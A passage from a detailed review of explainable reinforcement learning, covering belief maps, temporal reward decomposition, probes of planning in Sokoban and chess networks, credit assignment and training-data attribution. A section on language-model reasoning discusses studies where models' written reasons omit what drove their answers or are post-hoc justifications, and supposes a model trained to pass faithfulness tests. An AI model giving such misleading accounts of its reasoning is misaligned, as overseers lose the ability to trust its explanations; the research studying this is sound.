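because the old map yields the old Q-value, the single 1 picks out the present reward r, and the next pair's map yields Q(s′, a\*). This is the Q-learning update, so the condition still holds afterwards. (One line of the printed proof omits γ.) The proof also assumes that the state and action fix the reward. In blackjack they don't, since the dealer's hand is hidden, so Yau and colleagues added four states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

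The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. They start from random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree before the first update and the induction has no base case. Making both networks output zero at first would not be enough, because adjusting a network for one state also changes its output for others, and two separate networks change in different ways. Yau and colleagues still train such maps and find them informative, but warn that the maps could misrepresent an agent's intention.

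The map's size is another obstacle, because it needs an entry for every pair of state-action pairs. CartPole, divided into 162 states with two actions, has 324 state-action pairs, so its map needs about 105,000 entries. StarCraft II would have a billion states even if each of its nine variables took only ten values. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few meaningful concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. For StarCraft II, these might be "has barracks" and "is attacking".

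Their most useful example is a blackjack agent that learned from a small, fixed set of stored games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it expected to go bust more often than it should have. Simulating the agent would show that it stops early, but not the mistaken expectation that causes this. In Taxi, they subtracted the second-best action's map from the best action's map. In one state, the two maps followed different but equally good routes, an actual case of the ambiguity in the theorem.

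A belief map explains how a value arose. The agent never uses the map, and Yau and colleagues say they are not trying to describe the agent's internal computation. The StarCraft II agent of Madumal and colleagues would raise a further difficulty, because it picks actions with a policy network and uses its value estimates only during training. A map matched to those estimates would explain them more directly than it would explain the agent's actions.

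### When the reward arrives

The map also doesn't separate timing from probability. An entry of 0.81 for the marine could again mean that a marine is certain in two steps or likely in the next step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the value by time into a vector of rewards. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.26 and 3.52, but the reward vectors behind them are very different.

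| Route | Now | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Without discounting, each route is worth 4 points. The drone flies down only because the coins arrive sooner.

In general, the vector contains the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus a last entry for all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. To train the vector, the program takes the vector predicted for the next state, multiplies it by γ, moves each entry one place later and puts the reward just received in front. It then adds the last two entries together to keep the length fixed.

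Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, but the separate entries were inaccurate. The theorem of Yau and colleagues suggests that this happened because many different vectors have the same total, so an error in the total cannot show which entry is wrong.

This method has an advantage over belief maps because it explains an action using the same entries the agent adds up to choose it. But getting such an agent usually means retraining. Towers and colleagues started from trained agents for three Atari games and taught new networks to imitate and then improve on them. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training ran about 10% slower. The scores show that the change need not harm performance, but the vectors explain the new agents, not the ones they imitated.

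In one Space Invaders position, the vector had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, and later rewards were spread over many steps. Since these agents are usually trained with rewards of 0 or 1, a peak's height is roughly the probability of hitting an alien at that step. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted reward peaked early for "fire" and slightly later for "do nothing", and the two predictions matched after that, so waiting would only have delayed the reward.

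For the depot in the toy game, the vector would be 0, 0 and 0.81. It settles when the reward comes but omits the marine and the barracks. One partial remedy is to split the reward by type, as the bar charts in COViz do. Towers and colleagues credit the idea to Juozapaitis and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019 for rewards that are sums of separate parts. The agent learns one value for each part:

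Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part of the value has to assume that the agent behaves the same way later, or the parts would not add up to the value of any single policy. For the drone, flying down is worth 3.52 in coins and nothing in treasure. In StarCraft II, the split would separate destroyed units from destroyed buildings, but it would still not show how a depot leads to either.

### The probability of an event at each step

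*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) introduces temporal policy decomposition, which can include the missing events. The method replaces the reward with any outcome a person chooses. If the outcome is "trains a marine", it estimates the probability that the agent trains one exactly h steps after the current action.

For each horizon h, the program learns the expected total of the outcome over the next h steps:

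Q(h; s, a) ← Q(h; s, a) + α [ o + γ Q(h−1; s′, a′) − Q(h; s, a) ]

where o is 1 if the event happened at this step and 0 otherwise, a′ is the policy's choice in the next state, and Q(0; s, a) is zero. Subtracting neighbouring totals isolates a single step. With γ = 1, if the agent trains on average 0.2 marines in the first two steps and 0.9 in the first three, the probability of a marine at the third step is 0.7.

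The method needs transitions and a policy that can be queried, but no simulator and no change to the agent. The states and actions that Madumal and colleagues saved would be enough for events that can be recognised in them, provided the data cover the relevant situations. The method is a better-defined alternative to their recurrent predictor, which returns one later action without giving its time. It seems possible to learn the step-by-step probabilities directly from a different policy's data, since the shifting rule of Towers and colleagues learns the rewards of single steps that way. Ruggeri and colleagues maintain that this is impossible, which is why they use totals.

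The four ways of splitting a value give different answers about the depot in the toy game.

| Method | Result for building the depot |
|---|---|
| Belief map | Depot 1, barracks 0.9, marine 0.81 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | 0 now, 0 after one step, 0.81 after two |
| Reward decomposition by type | 0.81 from marines |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Barracks after one step and a marine after two, both with probability 1 |

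#### Ten units of fuel or nine

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi that has to collect a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and collect the passenger at about step 18 or later.

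One unit of fuel changes the whole plan, and an explanation in terms of the next state could not show this. The first case also includes a small chance of refuelling, because early traffic may force the taxi to turn back.

In another state, the question is why the policy moves south instead of east. Going south leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but the taxi has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel. This fits the rules, because the trip needs six successful moves and, if there is no fuel to spare, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Going east means refuelling first, which takes longer and carries a comparable risk. A designer might respond by raising the penalty for running out of fuel.

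Because this task is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the exact probabilities. The mean squared error of the predictions stayed below 0.0006 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. However, the largest errors are more worrying, and the average makes the method look better than it is because most events are very unlikely at most steps, when a prediction of zero is nearly right.

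| Event | Largest error, action the policy chose | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Answers to "Why not?" questions depend on the last column. In the worst case, the predicted probability of running out of fuel after an alternative action was wrong by about a third.

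Even correct predictions may not show that one action enables another. After the first action the agent follows its policy, so an agent that attacks now may still build the depot one step later. A test for enabling would have to prevent that. Unlike a belief map, these probabilities describe what the policy will lead to, which may not match the experience that shaped the policy.

### A plan inside a model-free agent

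All these methods add a new predictor to the agent or change what it learns. Another approach is to look for a plan that the agent's network already contains. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such a plan in an agent that plays Sokoban. In their version of this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

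The agent learned from 250 million transitions without a model of the game. Its network has three layers of memory, arranged as grids that match the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network runs through these layers three times before every move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

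#### Reading the plan

The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right or never). They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the value from the 32 numbers at that square. The probe has only 160 adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself.

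Probes trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the moves. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped. The predicted directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had a gap.

The paths changed while the network computed. In some puzzles they grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in others the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves better with each extra round of computation. Extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the point in training when the probes became accurate.

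#### Changing the plan

A probe can show that information is present but not that the agent uses it, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each direction, and adding this list to the numbers at a square makes the network represent that direction more strongly. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the long route's direction where that route began. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table compares success rates for these edits and for random lists of similar size, over 200 puzzles of each type.

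| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rate of the random edits had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some diverted the agent often. Edits using the probe weights diverted it more often in every case, and with much more consistent results. In the published examples, the plan decoded after an edit also followed the long route.

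This supports a distal explanation much more strongly than a prediction learned from behaviour does. If someone asks why the agent pushed a box up, one can read from its network that it plans to push the box right next, and changing that plan changes what it does. The explanation "so that it could push the box right" therefore describes a plan inside the agent.

### How the plan works, and how it can mislead

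*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a network of the same design. The network has 96 memory channels, each a grid of one number per square, and 59 of them showed where a box or the agent would go without the need for a probe. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels erased.

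Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a chosen alternative action at 10,000 moments. Editing the channels for box movement succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They argue that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. These rates aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who repeated their edits over a whole puzzle.

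The connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position. They extend a path one square at a time, and walls produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it. The network has therefore learned part of a transition model, although its model-free training did not require one.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because its network follows whichever path connects a box to a target first, and short paths normally connect sooner. The channels don't represent path length or the 0.1-point penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. Given the penalty, a natural explanation is that the agent prefers the shorter route because it loses fewer points. That explanation predicts the agent well in ordinary puzzles but gives the wrong reason for its choices.

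A network can also find a plan and then not follow it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that a network from the chess program Leela uses information about its own later moves. Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela learned by imitating the results of a search through possible games, so it is not model-free. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but it output a different one. The later moves of the winning line were still present in the network and affected its output. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the final layers replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Pushing the network away from safe play restored the winning move in 71.7% of cases.

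An explanation read directly from the internal plan would have been wrong in all these positions, because it would have attributed the chosen move to a winning line that the network had found and abandoned. Anyone explaining a move this way has to check that the plan leads to the action taken.

#### Future events in other networks

Evidence of planning is weaker outside puzzles. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a large landscape. A simple decoder could use an agent's memory to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. However, these agents were also trained to report their current position, and the decoder did no better than chance for agents without that extra training. The agents returned to good feeding places, but the researchers did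 not edit the agents' memory to test whether the predicted positions guided them.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story writing by language models, explains that predicting a future event from a network is weak evidence of a plan, because the information may be present because it helps with the current step. Stronger evidence requires a change to the network that affects both the future event and the steps that prepare for it. In StarCraft II, one could train a probe to predict from the agent's network whether it will build barracks within ten steps, and compare it with a probe given only the nine state variables. If the network contained a plan, suppressing its representation of "barracks" would stop the agent from building the barracks later and, more importantly for a distal explanation, make it less likely to build the depot now.

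It is unclear whether the StarCraft II agent would pass. The Sokoban network has a memory shaped like the board and several rounds of computation per move, both of which suit planning. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simpler type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

This work is becoming easier to automate. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents the Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without providing web access or the original results. Over three runs, the teams rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings of Bush and colleagues. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The 2025 paper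 could have been in the underlying models' training data, but memory is unlikely to explain the result, because other systems built on some of the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

### Reasons that a language model writes down

Reasoning models are language models trained, partly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A reasoning model playing StarCraft II might write "I will build a depot so that I can build barracks next", which is a distal explanation in the agent's own words. This explanation is faithful only if the goal of building barracks influenced the model's choice to build the depot.

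Probes suggest that language models carry some information about their later actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, in a navigation task with four possible moves. A probe correctly predicted the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a probe that had learned only that the model tends to keep going straight would also beat it.

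#### Does the action match the words?

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested language models at poker, using a simulator that supplies a correct action for every decision. The study distinguishes two steps, from reasoning to stated decision and from stated decision to action. The second step was very reliable, with the action contradicting the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An earlier method of extracting the decision from free text had put the figure at 22 to 26%, mostly because it misread the text.

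The step from reasoning to decision was weaker. Among the errors that Wang could interpret, a third of Haiku's came from misapplying a rule it had just stated, compared with 8% of DeepSeek's. In those cases, Haiku's decision was almost always too cautious.

A faithful explanation requires the model's actions to match its words, but a match proves little about a distal explanation. Once the model has written that barracks come next, that sentence becomes part of its input and may cause it to build the barracks, even if it chose the depot out of habit. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix software and found such habits. Agents that received no explicit plan fell back on workflows absorbed in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) also warns that an agent's plans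 and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome.

#### Do the words affect the action?

To test whether a model relies on its chain of thought, experimenters change the text and check whether the answer changes. They may cut the chain short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on what they changed. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises findings so far that answers often stay the same when the chain is shortened, and that models follow a corrupted step less after training for reasoning. Size seems to have the opposite effect. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever their later training.

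A capable model may notice a mistake and correct it, so ignoring one is not always a bad sign. Another test changes the situation instead of the text. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the StarCraft II model wrote that it needed a depot for barracks, one could give it a depot and ask again. If it still builds another depot when it already has plenty of room for marines, it had some other reason.

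This test can expose a false reason but may miss one that the model left out. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Models sometimes leave out what led to their answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) finds that this depends on where and how the hint reaches the model. A single faithfulness percentage would therefore mean little without the details of the test.

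The tests also measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step, without editing the written chain, and then checks whether the answer changes. Training a model to do well on one measure may not improve it on others. For example, a StarCraft II model could learn to build depots only when its text mentions barracks. It would then pass any test that deletes the sentence about barracks, but that sentence could still be a poor guide to what made the model write it.

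## Explaining an action by earlier events

An agent's action can also have distal causes in the psychologists' sense, meaning causes far in the past. These may be events earlier in the same game or in the games the agent learned from.

Suppose an enemy raid destroys 15 of the StarCraft II agent's 19 units, and a minute later the agent builds a depot. How much the raid explains the decision to build depends on whether the agent has a memory.

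### Agents with and without memory

If a policy sees the full state and has no memory, earlier events can affect its choice only through the present state:

P(action | present state, everything earlier) = π(action | present state)

The raid still passes the counterfactual test. Without it the agent would have had 19 units, and the surrogate tree predicts an attack for an army of that size. But the raid only explains why the agent has four units. It doesn't explain why the policy responds to four units by building a depot, because the policy would respond the same way if the agent had never had a larger army. The raid is worth mentioning to someone who is surprised that the army is so small.

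"Full state" here means everything the policy receives as input. Explanation systems often use a shorter description, which can make history seem to matter when it does not. If the policy's input includes enemy soldiers still standing near the base but the explanation's variables leave them out, knowing about the raid will improve predictions of the agent's next action even if the agent does not remember it.

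A recurrent policy carries information forward, as the recurrent network in the distal method does, so two identical observations can lead to different actions. In ordinary StarCraft II, players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. If a scout finds the enemy base and then dies, an agent with memory may attack the base several minutes later, partly because of the scout's discovery. An agent without memory could not use the discovery by then. Some agents fall in between, such as Atari agents whose input contains the last few frames.

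One way to test for such an influence is to keep the current observation but replace the memory with one from a game in which the scout found the base elsewhere. If the agent then attacks that other location, the stored discovery affected its choice. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) mentions two related methods for recurrent policies. One estimates whether each action depends more on the current observation or on earlier states. The other converts the network into a small state machine and looks for the steps that matter to its later transitions. Both require access to the network's internals.

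### Steps that decided the outcome

Saulières classifies methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of play or a single action. EDGE explains a sequence, by finding the steps that contributed most to the final reward. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards:

1. A recurrent network turns each step of each recorded game into a list of numbers, and summarises the game as a whole.
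2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, converts these lists into one number per step. It takes into account similarities between steps and between whole games.
3. A linear regression multiplies each step's number by a weight and adds the results to predict the final reward. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

The basic version uses the same weights for every game, so it mostly ranks time steps, such as step 150, rather than the events that happen at them. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues also include the steps that correlate strongly with the highly ranked ones. A step can also help predict the reward without having determined it. In a lost game of Pong, the method highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball, although the decisive mistake may have come earlier.

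To check the ranking, Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken run of important steps and replay the game up to that point. They make the agent act at random during the run and then let it finish normally. The score is

ln(length of the run / length of the game) − ln(change in reward / largest possible change)

and lower is better. If a run of 10 steps in a 200-step game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5, or about −2.3. EDGE scored best in all three games of the main test. In a second test, the agent had to act at random at the 30 steps that each method ranked highest across many games. With EDGE's choice of steps, the agent's win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the next-best method. In the other two games, EDGE's lead was only one or two points.

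*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds important steps by experiment instead of by predicting the reward. It trains a second network, the mask, which determines from each state whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the mask for replacing many actions while keeping the expected total reward close to the original. The important steps are those where the mask keeps the agent's action. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball travels away from it, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

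Across ten tasks, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. In StarCraft II, one of the ten tasks, taking random actions at the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked most important lowered the win rate by 83 percentage points. Doing the same at steps chosen by EDGE and two other methods lowered it by 70 to 77 points, but the standard deviations were 6 to 14 points, so StateMask's lead is uncertain. The main comparison also lacks a baseline of randomly chosen steps, which matters here because random actions at even poorly chosen steps might lose most games. StateMask requires an environment to play in and an agent that can be queried, so stored games are not enough.

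*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several agents. Random actions at the steps it selected reduced the reward by 15% in Pong and in a driving task, compared with 12% for StateMask and 13% for EDGE. The paper cites these larger drops as evidence that the method finds critical steps, but elsewhere it describes smaller drops as a strength of the method.

All three methods explain why a game went well or badly. If StateMask doesn't mask the depot step, we learn that a random action there would have reduced the reward, but not why the agent chose a depot. The difference between explaining an outcome and explaining an action is clearest for an agent that always acts at random. Replacing its actions with other random ones changes nothing, so StateMask would find no important steps. EDGE could still find steps that predict whether this agent won, but neither result would explain why it took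 any of its actions.

### Working back from a result

A method that works backwards from an outcome can produce something close to a distal explanation. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates*, start from a fact that is true at the end of a recorded sequence and search for the actions that brought it about. In their example, Bob works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and at the end he is not hungry.

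The program first examines the last four actions and gives each a score:

importance = P(fact holds k steps later | this action) − average of P(fact holds k steps later | each other action)

Eating scores highest. The program then looks for the features of the state before the meal that were enough to make it equally useful, and finds that Bob was hungry and the fridge was full. This becomes the new fact to explain. Of the four actions before the meal, shopping scores highest, so the explanation is that Bob is not hungry because he went shopping and then ate.

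In StarCraft II, the same procedure might start from "the agent has a marine" and find the action that trained it. It would then replace the target with "barracks exist" and work back through the actions that built the barracks and the depot. The result, in chronological order, is an opportunity chain that also includes the facts connecting the actions. The 2020 distal explanation leaves those facts out.

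The program needs the environment's transition probabilities, and it works only for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Looking back a few steps at a time keeps the calculation manageable. If each action can have three results, there are at most 81 possible sequences of results over four steps, but 531,441 over twelve. Like other comparisons that replace an action for only one step, this one may make the depot seem unimportant, because the agent could build it one step later.

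### Hindsight credit assignment

Learning algorithms have a similar problem, called credit assignment, which is to work out which earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Many standard methods give more credit to recent actions. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out that closeness in time is only a rough guide to relevance. They propose looking back from an outcome and estimating how relevant each earlier choice was to it.

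Let x be the state in which the agent chose, a an action, and y a state that occurred k steps later. The hindsight probability h(a | x, y) is the probability that the agent had chosen a, given that y followed. Dividing it by the policy's ordinary probability of choosing a gives a measure of relevance. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y after k steps | x, a) / P(y after k steps | x)

A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the chance of reaching y. A higher ratio means the action increased that chance, and a lower ratio means the action reduced it.

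For example, suppose the agent meets the same state 100 times, builds a depot 40 times and trains a worker 60 times. The table shows how often two events are true five steps later. (The definition uses a complete later state, but the arithmetic is the same for an event.)

| Five steps later (invented numbers) | After 40 depots | After 60 workers | Share that began with a depot | Ratio for the depot |
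|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks exist | 36 | 9 | 36 / 45 = 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 |
| An enemy scout is in view | 12 | 18 | 12 / 30 = 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 |

The depot doubled the chance of barracks compared with the agent's usual mixture of choices, and had no effect on the scout. For the worker, the ratio for barracks is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that these ratios can be used to calculate Q-values:

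Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ × ( h(a | x, X(k)) / π(a | x) ) × R(k) ]

Here X(k) and R(k) are the state and reward k steps later, and the sum runs over all later steps. The average covers every game that passes through x, whichever action the agent took there. If the barracks bring a single reward of 1 and γ is 1, the average reward over all 100 games is 0.45. The depot's value is then 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 and the worker's is 0.45 × ⅓ = 0.15, which match the success rates of 36 in 40 and 9 in 60. With this formula, games that began with a worker also contribute to the estimate for the depot.

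A second version calculates credit from the total return instead of a later state. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this credit as 1 − π/h. A depot that preceded a return of 1 would receive a credit of 1 − 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed the ratio for training, but it could also be used to give explanations such as "building the depot made barracks twice as likely". This claim is causal if x contains everything the policy uses, including any memory, because that rules out hidden common causes of the action and the later event.

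A serious limitation is that the calculation can't distinguish which outcomes an action contributed to if the agent always takes that action. If the trained agent always builds a depot in this state, every game begins with a depot, whether or not barracks follow. Both h and π are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and the depot gets no more credit for the barracks than for the scout. A well-trained agent often behaves almost this consistently, so the calculation works best on games from a policy that still varies its choices. It must also use that policy's own probabilities, because pooling games from different stages of training would mix several values of π.

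In practice, the hindsight probability has to be estimated. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as an ordinary prediction task, in which a network predicts the action taken in the present state from that state and a later one. The recurrent network in the distal method does almost the reverse, predicting a later action from the present one. The 2021 paper lists learning hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open problem.

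The original experiments used very small tasks. In one, the first of several decisions determined the final reward, and the agent received random rewards in between. The state version handled this noise best because it could ignore rewards the first decision did not affect. The return version did about as well as a standard method because the return it conditioned on included the noise.

### Experiences that shaped the policy

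A memoryless policy's training can explain why it responds to four units by building a depot, but earlier events in the game cannot. The most direct way to find out which training experiences mattered is to remove some, retrain the agent and see whether its choice changes.

The toy version of BuildMarines shows why removing experiences one at a time can mislead. The depot's value reached 0.81 after three games, through one essential update in each game. If we delete any one of these updates and repeat the rest exactly, the value after three games is 0, so each update seems responsible for the whole 0.81. After a fourth game, deleting any single update doesn't change the value, because another game supplies a replacement. No experience then seems to matter. Removing groups of similar experiences avoids this second problem.

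Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded games. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The method has five steps:

1. A sequence model converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, by averaging its outputs for all the states, actions and rewards.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories. In a small grid world, for example, one group contains trajectories that end in lava.
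3. The program combines the lists into a summary of the whole dataset, and makes another summary with each group left out.
4. For each group, it trains a new agent on the remaining data, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights.
5. To explain an action, it compares the original agent's choice in that state with the new agents' choices. It selects the groups whose removal changed the action most, and among these the one whose removal changed the data summary least.

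The program can then show a few trajectories from the selected group. In the grid world, it attributed the agent's move right to three trajectories, only one of which passed through the square where the agent stood. The others could still influence the move because, in Q-learning, each value depends on the values of the states that follow.

The method requires one extra training run per group of trajectories. Deshmukh and colleagues trained 10 additional agents for the grid world (60 trajectories), 8 for Seaquest (717) and 10 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (1,000). Removing Seaquest's trajectories one at a time would have taken 717 runs, and removing each possible pair would have taken 256,686. Once the additional agents are trained, explaining another action only requires running them on another state.

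#### Weak evidence in Seaquest

In the grid world, removing a group of trajectories and retraining changed between 2% and 14% of the agent's actions. In Seaquest, removing any of the eight groups changed 90% to 94% of them. The retrained agents therefore agreed with the original on only 6% to 10% of actions, while two players choosing at random among Seaquest's 18 actions would agree about 6% of the time. Such large changes suggest that retraining itself is unstable. This could be tested by removing randomly chosen trajectories, or by retraining on all the data with different starting weights. If the actions change just as often, the removed group doesn't explain the changes.

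When nearly every group passes the first test in step 5, the second test may determine the answer. In Seaquest, 57% of the attributions went to the two groups whose removal changed the data summary least, and the size of that change for each group is the same in every state.

Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest analysis with a different learning algorithm and interpreted the similar results as a sign of reliability. But the proportions of changed actions in the two tables are identical to four decimal places for all eight groups. Separately trained agents would almost certainly not produce identical values, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

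In their reproducibility study of *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) list the original paper's first main claim as being that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state. The original paper's tables contradict this in places. In Seaquest, the estimate was 86.0 with all the data, but 87.3 without one group of trajectories and 89.2 without another. In HalfCheetah, the estimate rose when any of three groups was missing. This may be because some recorded play is bad for the agent.

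*Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that groups of trajectories can also be hard to describe to a person. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for distinct behaviours within the trajectories and attributes actions to those behaviours. In StarCraft II, "building up the base" would be a more useful explanation than a whole game that also contains two battles and a retreat.

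#### Agents that collect their own data

The StarCraft II agent learned by playing, which makes it harder to define what removing an experience from its training data would mean. If it had never won with marines in an early game, it would have played later games differently and had other experiences. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids retraining by studying one stage of learning at a time. For each record in the latest batch of experience, it calculates the direction in which that record pushes the network's parameters and compares it with the direction that would make the action in question more likely. The more closely the two directions agree, the more the record contributed to the action.

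This can show which recent games strengthened the habit of building depots, but the habit may have begun much earlier. *RL-IF* (2026) criticises existing methods for covering only one round of training. It defines an experience's influence by leaving the experience out and following the effects over several rounds.

*D'BEAST* (2026) traces a driving agent's decisions to bad experiences by replaying a fixed training log exactly. It can delete a whole update or only the penalty in it. If only the penalty is deleted, the agent still learns what happened in a collision but not that it was bad, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the rest of the experience.

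The same idea could test a distal explanation read as referring to the agent's training. If the explanation is that the agent built a depot so that it could build barracks and train marines, one could replay the training log with the same transitions but without the reward for marines. In the toy game, the depot's value would then stay at zero. To test the part about barracks, one could keep the rewards and delete only the updates that passed value from barracks back to depots. If the agent still preferred to build depots, it would have learned to do so for some other reason.

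## Tests with people

The tests described so far examine agents and the programs that explain them, so they can't show whether an explanation helps the person who receives it. Researchers seldom check this. Saulières counts user studies in only 55 of 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) finds them in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, although its keyword search probably missed some.

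Madumal and his co-authors are an exception. They ran three studies with StarCraft II agents. In the first, people wrote their own explanations. The second tested action influence models, and the third tested distal explanations.

### Prediction, satisfaction and trust

The main measure in these studies is task prediction. A person sees some explanations, then watches the agent in a new situation and predicts what it will do next. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, recommend this as a quick way to find out how someone thinks a system works. They advise asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction, and using more than one kind of test. In earlier research they cite, people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

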